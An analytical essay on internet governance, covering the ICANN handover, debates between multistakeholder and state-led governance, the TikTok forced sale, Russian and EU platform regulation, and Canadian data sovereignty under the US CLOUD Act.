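The internet works as one network only if every name and number on it is unique, so someone has to keep the master lists. From 1998 ICANN did this under contract to the US Department of Commerce. Other governments objected to this from 2003, and it became harder to defend in 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance. On 14 March 2014 the department announced that it would give up its role and asked ICANN to organise work on a plan for the transition. The plan had to keep the system secure, keep the internet open and strengthen the multistakeholder model. The department also ruled out handing its role to a government or intergovernmental body, which excluded the International Telecommunication Union before the talks began.

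Scholte and Olga Cavalli, an Argentine government representative at ICANN, describe the next two years in their chapter. Three working groups, for names, numbers and protocols, drafted proposals for the handover. Governments held 15 of the 119 places in the names group and none in the other two. They had five of the 30 seats on the committee that combined the proposals. Another group worked out how to hold ICANN to account once Washington had left. ICANN's board accepted the plan in March 2016, and the handover took effect on 1 October.

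The longest dispute was over the Governmental Advisory Committee, through which states advise ICANN's board. It decides by consensus, so a single government can block the rest. Argentina, Brazil, France, Russia and others wanted more freedom to vote by majority. The US government and American businesses feared that governments would use majorities to capture ICANN. The US government also argued that Congress would not support the handover without a safeguard. The consensus rule stayed, and sixteen states recorded their dissent. Even when the governments agree, the board can reject their advice by a three-fifths vote.

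Governments became one of five groups in the new "Empowered Community", which can act together to reject ICANN's budget or dismiss its board. But they cannot take part when the other groups challenge a board decision that followed the governments' advice.

Cavalli and Scholte think the negotiators guarded against the wrong danger, spending enormous effort on a hypothetical government takeover and little on the companies that stood to gain influence when the US withdrew. Most constituencies in ICANN's largest policy body are commercial, including the firms that run and sell domain names. The chapter's main example is the address ending ".amazon". Amazon applied for it in 2012, governments of the Amazon region objected, and the advisory committee backed them in 2013 while the US abstained. The board at first refused the company but decided in its favour in 2019.

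One dispute does not prove that business has captured ICANN, and Cavalli and Scholte took part in the events they judge. Cavalli represented Argentina and signed the dissent, while Scholte advised the accountability group from outside. But they acknowledge that only about half of the governmental committee's members usually attend, that most of those who do are fairly passive, and that some answer to no electorate. They also acknowledge that states look after national publics, while many of the people ICANN's decisions affect live elsewhere. Cavalli and Scholte would give governments a vote on the board and let them decide by majority. Those reforms would keep the multistakeholder format, so the chapter supports Haggart's criticism of ICANN better than it supports putting states in charge.

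### The case for governing without states

Farzaneh Badii wrote the Internet Governance Project's hostile response to Macron in 2018. Badii repeated a colleague's point that states are often the source of the internet's problems, and urged non-state groups to organise. Those groups had previously protected their position by attending UN meetings and getting their role written into the official texts. Badii criticised the Forum's regulars almost as harshly, saying they moved between fashionable topics while serious discussion of new institutions shifted to less inclusive gatherings. This complaint partly supports Macron, who also thought the Forum produced too little.

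Milton Mueller gave a fuller defence in a keynote published by the Internet Governance Project (2024). He argued that the ICANN handover proved that a community can govern itself across borders in a small but important part of the internet. But ICANN's second president called the experiment a failure in 2002 and asked governments to rescue it, and by Mueller's count the organisation took thirteen years to become stable.

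Mueller nevertheless wants his own side to stop using the word "multistakeholder". ICANN's founders never used it. The internet community adopted it between 2002 and 2005, during the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), because it appealed to governments and campaigners at the UN. Any organisation can claim the label by inviting enough people, and it obscures the question Haggart asks, which is who decides. Mueller answers that the people who build and use the network should decide, as a transnational community, because a national government represents them only imperfectly.

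He thinks ICANN and the engineering bodies could not take on content moderation or digital currencies, and would do their present work worse if they tried. New bodies like ICANN would also be hard to create. Rivals had a reason to cooperate on ICANN because everyone gains from a single consistent list of names, but most digital problems offer no such incentive. For online speech, he expects overlapping networks of platforms and fact-checkers, with users and advertisers choosing between services. He still wants the state to act against violent criminals, ransomware gangs, fraud and the abuse of private data.

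Haggart could accept much of that list, so the main disagreement is over speech. Mueller concedes that the fact-checkers are self-appointed and that their mistakes raise questions about redress. An elected government can at least create a regulator and a right of appeal. Mueller is more convincing than Haggart on names and protocols, and his strongest examples come from democracies. In 2024 the US communications regulator was claiming authority over how internet providers route traffic, while European cybersecurity rules extended to the servers at the top of the domain name system. If every country issued its own rules for these shared resources, they could cause the technical fragmentation that Haggart says people need not fear.

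The UN's twenty-year review of the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS+20) left both models in place. In December 2025 the General Assembly made the Internet Governance Forum a permanent UN forum and reaffirmed the multistakeholder approach. ICANN kept its functions. The Forum still cannot make binding rules, so its survival is a modest victory for Badii's side.

### TikTok and the forecast of American decline

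In August 2020 the Trump administration moved to ban the Chinese apps TikTok and WeChat in the United States. It also announced a "clean network" that would exclude Chinese companies such as the equipment maker Huawei. Commentators feared the end of the global internet. Haggart (2020), in *The Last Gasp of the Internet Hegemon*, replied that the internet had always been an American network. He argued that multistakeholder bodies could make decisions only within limits that suited the United States, and that Washington was now changing those limits.

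The argument borrows from the political scientist Stephen Clarkson's work on North America. Canada and Mexico have some freedom to act, but the United States sets the framework and can change it alone. It did so when it tightened its borders after the attacks of September 2001, and again when it replaced the North American Free Trade Agreement. The new deal has an expiry clause, which lets the United States keep threatening to withdraw access to its market. Haggart argues that American officials promoted "internet freedom" partly because open networks gave American companies easy access to foreign customers.

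Haggart takes the alarm over TikTok as evidence of American power, since analysts would not have called the American measures a turning point unless they thought the United States was in charge of the internet. This is weak evidence, because any government with a large market can shut a company out of it. India had banned TikTok and WeChat in June 2020, and nobody concluded from this that India controlled the internet. The ICANN handover is better evidence for Haggart, because Washington set the conditions for its own departure and barred any other government from replacing it.

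Haggart ended the essay by predicting that cutting ties with China would put China, and probably many other countries, beyond American influence, because a dominant power stays dominant by making other countries depend on it. He suggested that the measures might be the hegemon's "final gasp".

Much of the 2020 plan soon failed. American courts blocked the measures against the two apps, and President Biden withdrew the orders in 2021. In 2024 Congress passed a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the American business or lose access to the country. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, but Trump, back in office, repeatedly delayed enforcing it. NewsRadio 910 WLTP's *TikTok Signs Deal To Launch New US Joint Venture* (2025) reported that TikTok agreed in December 2025 to form a US joint venture with investors including the software company Oracle. Techdirt's *TikTok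 Deal Done And It's Somehow The Shittiest Possible Outcome* (2025) reported that the Chinese government had approved the sale, and argued that the deal worsened the main problems people had complained about with TikTok.

ByteDance kept 19.9% of the new company, and Americans continued to use the same app. In July 2026, Mike Masnick reported on Techdirt's *bytedance* page, government lawyers decided that officials could use TikTok on government devices again, although the law against it was still in force. Masnick concludes that the security scare was baseless. His conclusion is stronger than the facts require, because control of the company did change, but it is hard to see why an app too dangerous for officials' phones became safe while ByteDance still owned a fifth of the company.

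These events count against a "final gasp". More than five years after the essay, the United States could still force a change of ownership on one of the world's largest platforms, although it needed Beijing's consent and the joint venture covers only American users. Haggart's forecast was about influence over other countries, which a sale inside the United States does not measure. Canada's continuing dependence on American cloud companies suggests that this influence has lasted. But Dwayne Winseck, a communications scholar cited in both the essay and the book, finds that ownership of undersea cables and exchange points is shifting towards Europe and large developing countries. The forecast has no date, so it may yet come true, but it had not by late 2026.

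TikTok also tests Haggart's preference for democratic rule-making. An elected Congress passed the law and the courts reviewed it, so it had a strong claim to democratic authority. According to Techdirt, a controlling stake then went to friends of the president. A government can follow democratic procedure and still hand a platform to private owners whom its users cannot remove.

### Russia's fines and China's investors

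Komaitis (2026) recalls in *Internet Protocols, Power and the Rebirth of the Border* that early internet engineers expected connectivity to dissolve borders. Russia has tried hard to restore its own border online, and Ilona Stadnik's chapter shows how far the results had fallen short of the laws by mid-2020.

A 2014 Russian law requires companies to keep Russian residents' personal data in the country. The regulator, Roskomnadzor, blocked the professional network LinkedIn for refusing, but it treated more popular services leniently. In 2019 Twitter paid a fine of 3,000 rubles, about $45, and challenged the order in court, while Facebook ignored the same fine. Neither moved its data, and a court then fined them four million rubles each, about $63,000. By July 2020 neither had paid. Russia had no way to collect, because no agreement obliged American courts to enforce the judgments.

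The Russian search engines obeyed the requirement to connect to the state's filtering system. Google refused and paid a fine of about $8,000, but afterwards began removing banned sites from its Russian results by hand, without officially admitting it. This fits Mueller's explanation, in a keynote that the Internet Governance Project (2020) published, that states get what leverage they have from organisations inside their jurisdiction.

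Russia's technical plans ran into similar trouble. A 2019 law on a "sovereign Runet", the Russian part of the internet, required network operators to install equipment to filter traffic and protect the network from foreign attack. Engineers objected that one device could not do both jobs. China had an easier task because it had far fewer internet providers and foreign connections than Russia, and a home market large enough to develop on its own.

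Stadnik judged that Russia could not in practice impose radical restrictions on foreign social networks because so many Russians used them. In March 2022, soon after invading Ukraine, Russia blocked Facebook and Twitter. The government had earlier held back because of the political and economic consequences of a ban, but it became willing to accept them. The block cut off the services but did not give Russia the control over them that its laws had demanded.

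The Russian fines suggest that a democracy that wants to regulate Facebook will find it harder to enforce a law than to pass one. Haggart's argument tends to leave out that some of the orders American companies resisted were attempts at censorship. In those cases, the state's weakness protected Russian users.

China controls its platforms much more firmly, but Lianrui Jia finds that it has needed foreign money to build them. Chinese rules bar foreigners from owning more than half of many internet businesses. Companies get around this with a structure called a variable interest entity. The company registers a shell abroad and sells shares in it to foreigners. The shell owns a subsidiary in China, which signs contracts with the firm that runs the service. Investors receive a claim on the profits but own no part of that firm. Officials have left the arrangement legally ambiguous because it brings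 in capital, much of it through American stock exchanges. Jia sees this as the United States exercising structural power, in Strange's sense, over China through finance, even though China blocks Facebook.

### Disinformation and the small-state objection

Julia Rone's chapter on the European Union returns to democracies. Rone distinguishes legitimacy from power, which is the ability to make a company do what it would rather not. European governments had too little of both when they tried to act against disinformation. False political claims are mostly legal in Europe, and governments had not agreed on what counted as disinformation or how much harm it did. An EU fact-checking project wrongly accused three Dutch media outlets of spreading disinformation, and the outlets sued.

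Days after Macron's speech, the French parliament passed a law letting candidates ask a judge to order the removal of false information in the three months before a vote, with a decision due within 48 hours. The Senate had rejected the bill twice, and more than fifty senators took it to the constitutional court. Twitter responded to the law's rules on political advertising by blocking the French government's own campaign to encourage voting, because it had not yet built a system for showing who had paid for ads.

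The European Commission feared accusations of censorship and chose a voluntary code, which the platforms and advertisers helped write. Some of the forty experts it convened complained that Facebook and Google had resisted proposals to examine their business models. Monique Goyens, who directed a European consumer association, alleged that the experts came under pressure because Facebook might stop funding journalism and research projects in which some of them took part. Rone calls this "preemptive cooperation", in which a company helps make the rules so that they will be weak.

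The public had had little say. Rone would use citizens' assemblies and parliamentary debates to decide what disinformation is before anyone removes it. She credits the British Online Harms White Paper with an open consultation but also reports the accusations of censorship. Her verdict is less positive than Haggart and Iglesias Keller's, and it shows that people will not necessarily accept a rule because an elected government wrote it.

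Rone's most serious objection to Haggart's programme concerns the size of states. In her phrase, "the big state" has returned. Germany and France can threaten to close a market that Facebook values, but Slovenia and Bulgaria lack that leverage and have fewer specialists who understand how the platforms work. Many smaller EU members either did nothing about disinformation or taught people to judge the news for themselves. Haggart's suggestion of breaking platforms up by country would help small states least, since a separate Slovenian Facebook would have only about two million potential users.

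Rone proposes that EU members negotiate a common strategy. The Union has since moved in that direction with the Digital Services Act of 2022, which lets the Commission fine the largest platforms up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. A small country gains real power this way, but its voters elect only a few of the people who make the common rules. In terms of Haggart's trilemma, it gives up some national sovereignty in exchange for a regional rule that a company might respect. That may well be a good choice for Slovenia, but a country with no such union to join may not have this option.

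Anita Gurumurthy, of the Indian organisation IT for Change, pressed this point when Haggart and colleagues launched the book at the 2021 Internet Governance Forum. She said that many developing countries could not restrain digital companies even if they wanted to, because trade agreements and development finance limit their options. She called for a renewed multilateralism in which public assemblies would advise intergovernmental bodies. She also thought that China's recent measures against its own technology companies showed it was more willing to upset investors than the book suggested.

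Ten Oever was wary of naming any one actor, including civil society, as the defender of the public good. He said governments had demanded access for surveillance throughout the network and had seldom argued for human rights in the engineering bodies. Haggart replied to the discussion by repeating that someone always makes the rules, and added that nobody can escape the state. He hoped Canadians would stop treating the internet as the Wild West and start discussing what the state's role should be. His reply answers people who want no government online, which ten Oever had not asked for. Ten Oever was worried about trusting governments to speak for the public, and that concern applies to democratic governments too.

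## Canadian data on American clouds and the charge of protectionism

American companies run many of the computers on which Canada's public services depend. A cloud service is computing that a company runs in its own data centres and rents out over the internet. According to *Whose Law Governs Canadian Data?*, a paper in the Balsillie Papers series, over 80 percent of Canadian cloud services rely on foreign infrastructure. Even the Department of National Defence depends on US-based providers for its Defence 365 platform.

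Microsoft (2025) announced in December that it would invest more than C$7.5 billion in Canadian data centres and AI infrastructure over the next two years, along with a plan to protect the country's digital sovereignty. The company would process Canadians' conversations with Copilot, its AI assistant, inside Canada and let customers hold their own encryption keys. Its contracts would commit it to challenge any government's demand for Canadian customers' data when it had legal grounds to do so. It would also use every legal and diplomatic means, including litigation, to resist any order to suspend operations in Canada. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said these protections would hold whoever led the US government, according to CP24's *Microsoft will ‘stand up to defend’ Canadian digital sovereignty, president says* (2025).

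### Haggart's reply to Microsoft

Haggart answered in The Conversation that Microsoft had promised something it could not deliver. He takes sovereignty to mean control, and in Brock University's *Microsoft’s investment in Canadian AI infrastructure puts data at risk* he says that control depends on which company runs the servers, wherever they are located.

His argument begins with American law. Until 2018 it was unclear whether a US warrant could reach emails that an American company stored abroad. Microsoft fought such a warrant up to the Supreme Court, but Congress changed the law before the court ruled, as the Congressional Research Service's *Cross-Border Data Sharing Under the CLOUD Act* recounts. The resulting *CLOUD Act* (2018) requires a provider to hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control" whether the data is inside or outside the United States. Building the data centre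 in Canada therefore does not remove the obligation. Haggart adds that the Act explicitly places US law above other countries' laws. This slightly overstates the Act's effect, because an American judge can cancel a demand that conflicts with foreign law, though only in narrow circumstances.

Haggart relies mainly on testimony from Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs. On 10 June 2025, a French Senate inquiry asked Carniaux to guarantee under oath that Microsoft would never pass data from the central purchasing body for French schools and town halls to the US government without French consent, according to heise online's *Not sovereign*. He replied that he could not guarantee it, but that it had never happened. PPC Land's *Microsoft can't protect French data from US government access* reports that he also said Microsoft resists unfounded requests and tries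 to send the authorities to the customer instead. His testimony shows that Microsoft will obey a valid American order, but not that such orders are common.

Haggart thinks the law is only half of the problem. American technology companies need their government to negotiate favourable trade terms and to buy their products, so officials can pressure them without going to court. Tusikov calls this "shadow regulation". In *Chokepoints*, Tusikov (2016) found that after mass protests stopped the Stop Online Piracy Act, a US bill, in 2012, a small group of companies carried out much of it anyway through private agreements that the US government tacitly backed. *Revenue Chokepoints* describes how payment companies such as PayPal and Visa stopped serving websites that sold counterfeit goods, and how Google, Yahoo and Microsoft withdrew advertising services. These cases show that informal pressure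 works, but none of them involved handing over a customer's files. The surveillance that Snowden revealed is a closer precedent, because technology companies helped American intelligence agencies collect foreigners' data.

Haggart also fears that Canada could lose services altogether. In an interview with Hasan (2026), he pointed to Meta, which has blocked news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada since 2023 because a Canadian law would make it pay publishers. Meta made this choice for commercial reasons, so the case shows that a company can withdraw a service from a whole country, but not that Washington can make it do so. SAP's *Canada needs AI power and control* (2026) mentions a more direct example, a government directive to suspend access to the AI models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. But SAP has a commercial interest, since it competes with Microsoft in cloud services, and restricting new AI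 models is a less severe step than cutting off a government's email.

Tusikov and Haggart had already applied this thinking to Canada's AI strategy in the magazine Policy Options in November 2025. They argued that Ottawa was treating its rift with Washington as a temporary trade dispute, even though the United States was becoming authoritarian. Their best example is Cohere, a Toronto AI company with which the government had signed a $240 million deal. Cohere runs its new Ontario data centre with CoreWeave, a New Jersey cloud company, so public support for a Canadian company also benefited an American supplier. They asked for a full public review instead of the government's 30-day consultation.

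The article goes well beyond Carniaux's testimony when it says he admitted that American companies will follow the US regardless of other countries' laws. It also calls generative AI an unproven technology, which no longer holds. This second mistake does not weaken the argument about dependence, because the more useful AI becomes, the more a country has to lose if a foreign government can withhold it.

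### A patient's file in Toronto

Suppose a Toronto hospital keeps a patient's file in a local data centre run by a US company. Canadian police can seek a court order for the file. The US Cloud Act gives American prosecutors no right to browse through the hospital's records, but they can get a warrant for the company to hand over the file if they show a US court probable cause to believe that it contains evidence of a crime. They do not have to tell the hospital, according to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *Cloud Act establishes framework to access overseas stored electronic communications*, so the hospital might never learn of the warrant.

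If the hospital does not know about a demand for its data, only the company can object. The Act gives the company 14 days to ask the court to cancel or narrow a demand that would make it break a foreign country's law. The company can do this only if the customer is neither American nor resident in the United States, and if the foreign country has an agreement with Washington on access to data. Even then, the judge weighs American interests against the other country's and may still enforce the demand. Britain and Australia have such agreements, and Canada began negotiating one in 2022. Inside Privacy's *CLOUD Act creates new framework for cross border data access* explains that without an agreement, the company must rely on common-law rules for conflicts between countries' laws, which the Act preserves. *Whose Law Governs Canadian Data?* concludes that a company's promise to object may delay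 disclosure but cannot replace the protection of Canadian law in a Canadian court.

If the hospital encrypts the file and only it holds the keys, the company can hand over only scrambled data. Microsoft's *CLOUD Act What it is and is not* states that the Act does not override this protection. But the hospital's software has to search the record and show it to a nurse, and ordinary software does this with decrypted data. Microsoft promised to bring "confidential computing" to its Canadian data centres in 2026. This keeps data encrypted and isolated even while a machine is working on it, but the hospital must still trust the company's software to work as described. Holding the keys therefore protects the hospital well against a prosecutor with a warrant, but less well if the company has agreed under pressure to alter its product.

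Encryption keys do not help if the service stops. The company can switch it off, and the US government might order the company to do so. Microsoft has promised to fight such an order, but doctors could not wait for a court to rule. The hospital would need a current copy of its records somewhere else and another system to run them on.

France shows how easily a government can put this off. It launched a national health data platform on Microsoft's cloud in 2019, intending to move it after two years. The French Senate's *L’urgence d’agir pour éviter la sortie de route* found in 2025 that nobody had carried out the plan to leave. The health ministry maintained that only Microsoft had met all its requirements. Documents the senators obtained suggested that a French alternative had met the security requirements, but would have cost more and taken five to eight months longer. The senators expected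 a move to cost far more by then than a protected system would have at the start.

### Control without Canadian ownership

Lawrence Zhang, a former adviser to Canadian cabinet ministers, agrees with Haggart that control matters more than where the servers are, but rejects Canadian ownership as the way to get it. Zhang wrote *From Sovereignty to Control*, which the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, published through its Ottawa centre in April 2026. ITIF discloses that Microsoft Canada helped pay for the work and says it kept full editorial independence. Microsoft has an obvious interest in the conclusion, but several of Zhang's arguments are still good.

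Canadian ownership does not put data beyond the reach of foreign courts. A US court claimed jurisdiction over a German company that had no American office because its website served American customers. That case was a dispute between businesses and involved no warrant for data, but it shows how little contact with the United States may be enough for a US court to claim jurisdiction. Canada makes similar claims. An Ontario court ordered the French company OVHcloud, through its Canadian subsidiary, to disclose data stored in France.

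ITIF also thinks supporters of a "sovereign cloud" worry about the wrong threat. Microsoft, Google and Amazon have not disclosed any case of giving a Canadian business customer's cloud content to US law enforcement, but attackers linked to China broke into at least 20 Canadian government networks in four years. Such breaches usually result from stolen passwords and badly configured systems, which Canadian ownership would not fix. The largest providers spend far more on security than any Canadian rival could.

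This comparison is strong evidence that American warrants are not the main danger to Canadian data, but Haggart does not claim they are. He worries about what a hostile government might do with power it has so far used little, and past criminal requests are a poor guide to that. PPC Land also points out that companies' public reports often leave out classified requests. The comparison still matters for spending, because money spent on replacing Microsoft cannot also pay for better defences against the attacks already happening.

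The cost objection does apply to Haggart's position. Cloud services become cheaper and more capable as they serve larger markets, so ITIF expects a Canadian copy to cost more and do less. It thinks Canada's more urgent problem is that its companies are slow to adopt technology and to grow. Haggart told Brock University that Canada should develop in-house systems that can "replicate the functionality" of Microsoft's and Google's products. He admits this would be a huge challenge, but he doesn't estimate the cost or say which systems should come first. The French experience suggests that waiting can also be expensive, but it doesn't show that building everything at home is affordable.

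ITIF compares the cloud to GPS, the American satellite navigation system, which Canada uses without owning. The comparison is weaker than it looks because a GPS device only receives signals, so using it does not put anyone's medical file under American control. The European Union also decided that relying on GPS was a risk and built its own system, Galileo.

ITIF proposes that governments write safeguards into their contracts instead of relying on domestic ownership. Customers would hold the encryption keys for sensitive data, and providers would report foreign demands and accept liability for breaches. Critical systems would have backups, and customers could move their data and software to another provider. ITIF also wants Canada to pass a blocking statute, which would forbid companies from obeying foreign disclosure orders that conflict with Canadian law. It would reserve the strictest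 controls for defence, intelligence and classified systems.

Canada may find it harder to combine the blocking statute with American cooperation than ITIF suggests. The CLOUD Act requires a partner country to remove legal restrictions that would stop companies from answering valid American requests. To have both the statute and an agreement with Washington, Canada will probably have to exempt requests made under the agreement. The statute would then protect Canadians mainly against demands made outside the agreement.

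Moving between providers would address Haggart's fear of losing a service only if there is a suitable alternative. A hospital that can switch from Microsoft to Amazon or Google has protection against a price rise or a technical failure, but much less against an order from Washington, which could bind all three companies. ITIF's programme therefore needs some capacity outside American control, even if Canada does not own it. An article in Policy Options (2026) takes a middle position that better addresses this problem. It argues that Canada should not try to build all of its AI infrastructure alone, but should be able to "leave, switch, audit and endure", and should judge success by whether a hospital or tax agency can keep working under stress.

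### Trade retaliation and closed networks

The US government treats many of these policies as barriers to trade. On 18 February 2026 Secretary of State Marco Rubio signed a cable telling American diplomats to oppose foreign rules on how US companies handle data. Reuters obtained the cable, and CP24 published its report as *U.S. orders diplomats to fight data sovereignty initiatives* (2026). Rubio argued that such laws disrupt the flow of data, raise costs and security risks, and give governments powers that can enable censorship. In March the US Trade Representative listed Canada's sovereign computing plan as a trade barrier, according to the Canadian bank RBC. ITIF warns that Washington could respond by making it harder for Canadian companies to sell to American governments.

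Rubio's warning about censorship has some merit, since Russia has used data rules to seek control over foreign platforms. But the cable is aimed mainly at data localization laws, which require companies to store data inside a country. Haggart puts little weight on localization because he thinks it makes little difference where the servers are. The threat of retaliation is more relevant to his case. Any plan to replace American suppliers in government would cost them sales, whatever Ottawa's reasons, and Canada depends heavily on the American market. Haggart could rightly answer that a country that cannot change its software supplier without risking punishment has already lost some control, but Canadian exporters would still bear the cost of any retaliation.

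Critics also argue that a democracy cannot build closed national infrastructure without damaging its open economy. ITIF expects a Canada-only cloud to break the links between Canadian companies and their foreign customers, suppliers and software. CIGI's *Canada’s AI Strategy Is Missing a Foreign Policy* warns that allies with separate AI systems may find it harder to operate together militarily.

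These are sound objections to a closed system, but Haggart does not propose one. He told Hasan that the alternatives need not be Canadian, that European companies would concern him less, and that Canada should ask which parts of its data infrastructure are essential enough to protect. This also weakens the charge of protectionism, because a protectionist would be unlikely to send the business to France or Germany. The charge still has some basis, because Haggart also wants public money for homegrown technology, which would help Canadian companies whether or not it made anyone's data safer. He is also less selective than ITIF about what counts as essential, and his examples include email and office software, which nearly every public employee uses.

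### Ottawa's definition and the European alternative

In January 2026 Haggart complained that it was unclear what Prime Minister Mark Carney meant by a "Canadian sovereign cloud". Evan Solomon, the minister responsible for AI, had been open to including American companies and said that "sovereignty does not mean solitude". In late November the government adopted a firmer definition for its AI Compute Access Fund, which helps companies pay for computing power. A sovereign provider must be a Canadian corporation whose ultimate owners and decision-makers are Canadian, and it must keep its machines and data in Canada. The fund covers up to 80% of eligible costs for companies that use such a provider, and up to 50% for those that use a foreign company's Canadian subsidiary.

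In *The Three Branches of Digital Sovereignty* (2026), Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, compares this definition with the government's own aims. He thinks it does most to reduce dependence on foreign vendors and goes some way towards keeping foreigners from interfering in how services run. It does less to protect data, because American courts consider a company's links to the United States and its control over the records, not who owns it. A Canadian-owned provider with American operations can therefore qualify as sovereign in Ottawa and still receive a US warrant. In its own digital sovereignty framework, the government accepts that it has full legal control only when it runs a service itself or the provider operates entirely under Canadian jurisdiction.

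Haggart is closer to Geist than to the government on this point. He considers companies "based or working in the U.S." vulnerable to pressure, a stricter standard than Canadian ownership. That standard also complicates his European alternative, because large European providers such as OVHcloud do business in the United States too.

Canada has nevertheless moved in the direction he recommends. At a summit in Montreal in October 2026, Canada and the European Union promised each other access to their cloud and AI markets and concluded Canada's first Digital Trade Agreement (Geist, 2026, *The Law Bytes Podcast, Episode 281*).

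Geist doubts that this will make Canada more independent. *What If the U.S. Demanded This?* (Geist, 2026) examines the EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, which would restrict the cloud services that European public bodies can use for sensitive work. Companies under foreign control could not host the EU's classified information unless the European Commission had approved their home country. For approval, Canada would have to meet the EU's privacy standard, keep its cloud market open and give European companies equal access to public contracts. It could not keep powers over cloud providers that conflicted with European limits on government access to data. The EU could later withdraw its approval. Geist argues that Canadians would be alarmed if the United States asked for the same terms.

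The comparison is fair about the terms, but it leaves out what matters most to Haggart, the other government's conduct. The European Union has not threatened to annex Canada. Having two groups of suppliers would also make it harder for either to dictate to Ottawa. But the European conditions would limit any policy of buying Canadian and give Brussels influence over Canadian privacy and surveillance law. Haggart objects to the EU imposing its rules on others, and he has not explained how Canada could rely on European technology without accepting some of them.
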